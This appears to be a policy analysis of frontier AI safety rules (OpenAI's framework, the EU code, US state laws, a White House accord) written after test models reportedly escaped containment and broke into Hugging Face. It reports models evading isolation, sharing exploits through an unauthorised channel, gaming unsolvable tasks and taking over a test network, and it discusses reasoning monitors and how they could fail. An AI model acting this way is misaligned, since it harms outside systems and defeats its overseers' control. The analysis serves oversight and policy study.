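The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that are useful to attackers. The framework warns that such a model, if it could also act alone for long periods, might evade isolation or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. So OpenAI's threat model included roughly what happened in July.

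The safeguards attached to that threat model had different scopes:

- *Security practices.* These apply to High models during development. They include dividing networks, isolating workloads, limiting access to what each job needs, patching, round-the-clock incident response and practice attacks on research systems.
- *Safeguards against misaligned models.* At the High level for cybersecurity, the framework requires these for "large-scale internal deployment".
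- *Formal review.* This covers new deployments, including important agents (models that act through software tools) used only inside the company. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

The security practices therefore covered the infrastructure for internal tests, at least for models at the High level. It is much less clear that the other two did. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the framework does not specify whether running a test counts as deployment. An internal advisory group decides unclear cases.

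The framework also calls for testing versions of a model that almost never refuse dangerous requests. That makes sense, because refusals would hide what the model can do. But it means OpenAI runs some of its least restrained models in its test environment, which therefore needs stronger containment than an ordinary office network.

The list of security practices looks like a baseline but sets few required levels. For example, it calls for isolation without saying what the isolation must withstand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected in 2025 that nobody could judge a company's security from principles like these, and that the list lacked accountability.

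### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's plan after the incident combines familiar security controls with measures that make sense only for AI.

| Area | Standard controls | Measures specific to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access | Outbound traffic only to approved destinations, several independent barriers, and no way for a workload to change its own limits | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk model workloads, apart from a controlled service |
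| Confined execution | Virtual machines that separate code from its host, and hardened shared services | Mandatory confinement for high-risk code that a model runs |
| Security testing | Wider searches for flaws and regular practice attacks | OpenAI's own models as automated attackers |
| Monitoring | A common minimum of logging, more sensors and decoys | Automated review of models' written reasoning, and tools to stop tests by type of agent or task |
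| Incident response | Severity levels, named teams and clear authority to shut systems down | Triggers for unauthorised coordination between agents or attempts to cross a boundary |
| Training | None | Rewards that discourage unsafe conduct, and alignment tests on models used only internally |

OpenAI lists 14 measures for its research infrastructure. By a rough count, 11 are standard controls, and the other three use AI for testing or stop AI tests quickly. NIST's moderate and high baselines already include blocking all network traffic that isn't explicitly allowed, and the high baseline includes penetration testing. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that "the underlying tactics are not new", although the speed was new.

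OpenAI says its new design sets "higher baseline protections across research infrastructure" and adds safeguards for riskier work. So after a failure of its own risk management, the company chose a baseline with tiers. But it chose these measures itself, and its report describes several as still in development.

### What a baseline would have changed

Installing patches promptly would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. The models got online through a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so OpenAI had no patch to install. Patching might have helped on 19 July, when models used a recently published flaw to gain more control of OpenAI's own systems, but that episode did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

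Stronger separation and tighter access limits had a better chance of reducing the harm, because they can contain an attacker who has found an unknown flaw. How much they help depends on whether models can learn from one another. In an invented example, a developer runs 5,000 tests, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a given barrier. With one barrier, the chance of at least one escape is about 99%. With two independent barriers that each test must break by itself, it falls to about 0.5%. But if the first model to break the outer barrier can show later models how to do it, those models face only the inner barrier, and the chance of at least one escape rises to about 96%.

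OpenAI's models did share discoveries. When models do this, a second barrier is useful mainly because it gives staff time to act after the first one fails. In the example, stopping all tests as soon as the first barrier fails would keep the chance of an escape well below 1%. OpenAI's responders were in roughly this position on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and they let the tests continue.

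A baseline that required only monitoring and an incident response team would have changed little, since OpenAI already had both. A more useful rule would require staff to stop any test in which a model has crossed its boundary until they understand why. OpenAI has now adopted something close to this, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

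OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after learning what to look for, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questions how effective such monitoring is and reports a warning from Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, that future models may not reason in ordinary language, which would make their plans much harder to read.

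NIST's baselines also leave out insider threats, so even the high baseline would not have prepared OpenAI well for an attacker that started inside its network. Many security experts quoted by Fortune advise companies to treat AI agents much like potentially rogue employees. Newer OpenAI models later took over AISI's hardened test network, where nobody was responding to alerts. A baseline for AI developers would have to treat the model itself as a possible attacker.

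Some of the danger was specific to this test. Its creators had warned that some of the 898 tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel. When models could not solve a task honestly, they looked for another way to get the answer.

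No general security catalogue would include removing unsolvable tasks from a developer's tests. Finding that hazard takes someone who understands how models respond to rewards, which is a good argument for bespoke analysis. Identifying another possible safeguard, an instruction to stay within bounds, also takes that understanding. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product cut models' tendency to attack other systems to less than 1% of the previous rate. A test of maximum hacking ability cannot use filters that block hacking, but it might be able to keep an instruction of this kind.

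The containment failure itself was probably less specific to OpenAI. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems. If several developers have the same weakness, a minimum standard for all developers' test environments would fix more than a rule for one company.

### The employees' warnings

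Two OpenAI employees had identified part of the problem months earlier. They emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

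The newspaper also spoke to independent researchers who had found flaws that exposed staff messages and could have exposed code and users' chats. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers submit (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation). He added that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some AI development.

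The two accounts of how OpenAI treats outside reports conflict, and the employees were anonymous, although the newspaper saw their emails. If their account is right, OpenAI's own staff had found the risk, but the company had no reason to act that could outweigh a release date. Some of the health organisations audited under HIPAA had likewise identified risks and done nothing about them. A mandatory minimum would have given the two employees a requirement to cite, as the encryption laws did for hospital security officers. After the intrusion, OpenAI imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", a trade-off that its executives had reportedly been unwilling to accept earlier.

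### What the "Critical" rating changed

In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model at that level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

In response to the rating, OpenAI tightened isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored how it used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also restricted who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's plan to offer them first to a group of testers and then, through a separate programme, to more people doing defensive work.

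The rating also removes most of the doubt about internal tests, because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing safeguards earlier in development more generally, and that it denied this was simply a reaction to the incident.

However, the April 2025 framework does not specify what the Critical safeguards should be. It requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified them. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was still rewriting the framework, and it released Astra 16 days later. Because the 2025 text set no standard for judging whether the new protections were enough, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

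A Critical rating also comes too late to be the main protection for tests. OpenAI's framework requires its full safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical level. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached that level.

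## What the EU code, state laws and the White House accord require

OpenAI alone judged Astra's new safeguards under its own framework. But it and other developers now also face outside rules from the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House. Only the EU code lists particular safeguards that a developer must adopt or replace with an equivalent, and nearly all of them concern security.

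### What the EU code fixes

The AI Act is binding, but its duties for the most capable models are broad. Providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign the code can demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

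Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

Every signatory of the EU code must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. Anthropic could drop radiological and nuclear weapons from its own policy in 2026, but as a signatory it must still assess them.

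The code also fixes much of the procedure:

- *Before release.* The company completes its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. The report must justify the release and include at least five random samples from each relevant test.
- *Outside testing.* Independent evaluators test the model. Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.
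- *After release.* The company gives independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot hold up publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review of its August report.
- *Revision.* The company reviews its framework at least once a year and explains every change in a public or private changelog, which the AI Office can read.

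The security rules come closest to a baseline. A signatory first names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That minimum is similar to RAND's Level 3. It then adopts a list of measures, including multi-factor authentication, regular software updates, encryption of unreleased weights, a register of every place copies are stored, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and independent security reviews. The list also includes isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out, which many security catalogues would leave out.

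A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the substitute in its report to the AI Office. The payment card standard's customized approach is similar, except that an assessor must test the substitute. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### What signatories decide

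The rules on misuse are much looser. Signatories must adopt "appropriate" safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them. The code lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, such as removing dangerous training data, filtering requests and answers, and releasing a model in stages, but requires none of them.

Signatories also set their own capability thresholds, which the code calls tiers. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has reduced it.

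That firm prohibition still binds Anthropic in Europe, even though the company removed the implied promise to pause from its own policy. But each signatory sets the threshold at which the prohibition applies. In the earlier example of 10,000 novices, one signatory might set its threshold in percentage points and accept the model, while another might set it as a multiple of past successes and reject the same model. Both could do so while following the same procedure, since both thresholds are measurable.

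The AI Office could still challenge a weak justification. The code repeatedly calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", so its requirements can become stricter as practice improves, without an amendment. If one developer builds a filter that resists nearly all jailbreaks, the AI Office has grounds to ask the others why theirs are worse. But the wording is as vague as the proposed HIPAA rule's "prevailing cryptographic standards", and the requirements become stricter only after somebody has improved on current practice.

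CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". That is accurate for the procedure and the security measures. For misuse, the chapter requires all companies to carry out and document bespoke risk analysis, but their safeguards may differ.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and order a company to fix problems, according to a Chinese report (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

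Using these powers takes staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chapter's lead authors had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover five to 15 companies. On that assumption, 36 staff would mean two to seven people per company, far more than the US health data office could spare.

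That ratio could worsen quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The lead authors warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold so that staff could concentrate on the most advanced models.

The Hugging Face intrusion happened three weeks before the new powers took effect, so it did not test them. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know of it. OpenAI discovered its role on 19–20 July, so it had until about 25 July to report, if the rule covers a research prototype under test. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers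 more actively.

### A promise the state can enforce

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework and follow it.

The law requires a framework to cover thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. It defines the relevant harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's newer governance document uses the same figures, which probably come from this law.

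SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect their model weights, but it doesn't require any particular technical safeguard and has no counterpart to the EU's list. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own promises, the law gives them some reason to promise less. A company that promised two people would approve every login, then let this lapse, could be fined up to $1 million per violation, while a rival that promised only that staff would log in with passwords would keep its promise as long as they did.

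However, SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can no longer weaken a commitment without explanation, as xAI and Google DeepMind appeared to do in 2025. The law also makes existing promises more credible, because a large developer that broke a promise to share evaluation results, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now risk a penalty. It protects employees who report serious dangers, which might have helped the two who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring.

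New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model from January 2027. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee compliance. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines. Even the original bill let developers choose their safeguards, so neither state has come close to enacting a baseline.

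A developer can satisfy the American and European rules with one document. METR (2025) annotated a framework to show which clauses come from California's law and which from the EU's.

### Four commitments at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments:

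1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
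4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The first commitment lets the company choose its controls, and the last three are about checking them. The promise that models will not hack is stricter because it specifies a result without exceptions. A single intrusion like the one in July would break it, however careful the company had been.

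The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

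### Whose minimum standards?

The available wording of the White House accord suggests that each company will write its own minimum standards rather than follow a common baseline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that signatories committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The White House did not publish a common list of standards or name anyone to write one. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also did not define the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The quoted statement doesn't rule out a shared text, and the companies could draft one through the Frontier Model Forum, which Faisal says will now handle communication with the task force.

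The external auditor will assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but if each company writes its own standards, the company also decides what is intended. If a company intends its filter to block half of all dangerous requests, an auditor who confirms that it does so has done the job, although the filter is poor. A payment card assessor at least has an outside list to compare with. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as merchants do, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

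Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). California's SB 53 might unintentionally provide one, because the state can fine a company for ignoring accord standards that it writes into the framework it publishes under that law. A company that keeps the standards in a separate internal document avoids much of that risk, so outsiders should check where each company puts them.

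The federal government's other tools are mostly voluntary or secret. In October, after the State Department reported that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The directive is a specific rule about what to do after a failure, which OpenAI's responders lacked in June.

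An executive order from June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. If a model meets the threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to it up to 30 days before they give it to their first outside partners. The head of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Keeping a threshold secret may stop developers from training a model to stay just below it, but it also prevents other companies from using the threshold to improve their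 own safeguards.

### One new model under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. It has signed both the EU code and the White House accord, and the model is large enough for the state laws to apply. The model is more capable than any model with public weights, and tests can't rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

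| Question | EU code | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company examine the biological risk? | Yes, with model tests and an estimate of the risk | Yes, by the method in its framework | Yes, by monitoring it with its own controls |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The company, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The company | The company |
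| Must it block weapons questions? | Only if it needs to in order to make the risk acceptable | Only if its framework promises this | Only if its own standards require this |
| Must staff use a second factor to reach the weights? | Yes, or an equivalent measure | Only if its framework promises this | Only if its own standards require this |
| Who outside the company sees its case? | The AI Office, before release | The public, through a summary at release | The external auditor, with no fixed date |
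| What is the largest fine? | $600 million | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York | None |

For the EU, the company has to complete its framework by 15 February and send its report before 1 March. In California it can publish its summary on the day of release. No federal official has to approve the model.

The fines create very different incentives. Suppose the company has skipped a promised test, running it would delay the release at a cost of $50 million, and releasing without it carries a 20% chance of the maximum fine. The expected EU fine is $120 million, so delaying the release is cheaper than risking the fine. In California, the expected fine for one violation is $200,000, far less than the cost of the delay. Lawsuits and lost trust could easily cost more than either fine, but California's penalty by itself gives a company of this size little extra reason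 to run the test.

The reporting rules also differ when a model escapes its developer's control. Suppose that during a test a model breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody. The EU code would probably require a report within five days. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It has another category for models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but this excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and applies only if the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer could therefore reasonably argue that it need not report the break-in to California. The federal task force's October instruction is broader and would cover the break-in, whatever legal force the instruction has.

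### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping models safe and secure, and closely monitor how they did so. Regulators would urgently build their own expertise, then write more specific rules as good practice became clear. Anderljung later became one of the EU code's vice-chairs.

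Schuett and colleagues base this on three assumptions, which are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions still hold fairly well for testing whether a model can help with weapons, but not for login security. The right time to move from principles to rules can therefore differ between safeguards, as Schuett and colleagues accept.

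The state laws adopt only half of the proposal. They leave the content to developers but don't give officials the close, expert supervision meant to make up for vague requirements. The EU's version is more complete, and the chapter's lead authors recommended regular reviews of the text, for example every two years. Without such reviews, a temporary principle can easily become permanent. US health regulators waited more than two decades before proposing to replace their flexible security rule.

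Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the federal government to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside developers' offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would be a fixed rule that applied regardless of the developer's own analysis. Most of his other proposals would strengthen bespoke analysis by having outsiders check it.

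A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. After Politico published it in October, safety advocates objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving in court that catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Proving imminent danger is especially hard when most of the evidence belongs to the developer. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

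David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, often by burdening smaller rivals. The concern has some basis, because compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. California's revenue threshold spares the smallest developers, and a federal law could do the same.

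A company can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. If the law only requires developers to follow standards they wrote themselves, the largest companies have more influence over the rules than if an independent body published a list. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who writes the requirements and whom they cover, but it doesn't show that voluntary standards avoid capture.

Others in the debate care more about verification. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without independent checks and records made when decisions are made. Such records would help whether a company uses baseline safeguards or bespoke risk analysis, because an investigator can't tell whether it followed either one if staff wrote down their reasons only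 after an accident.

Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, about two weeks after the six companies are due to have their own minimum standards in place.
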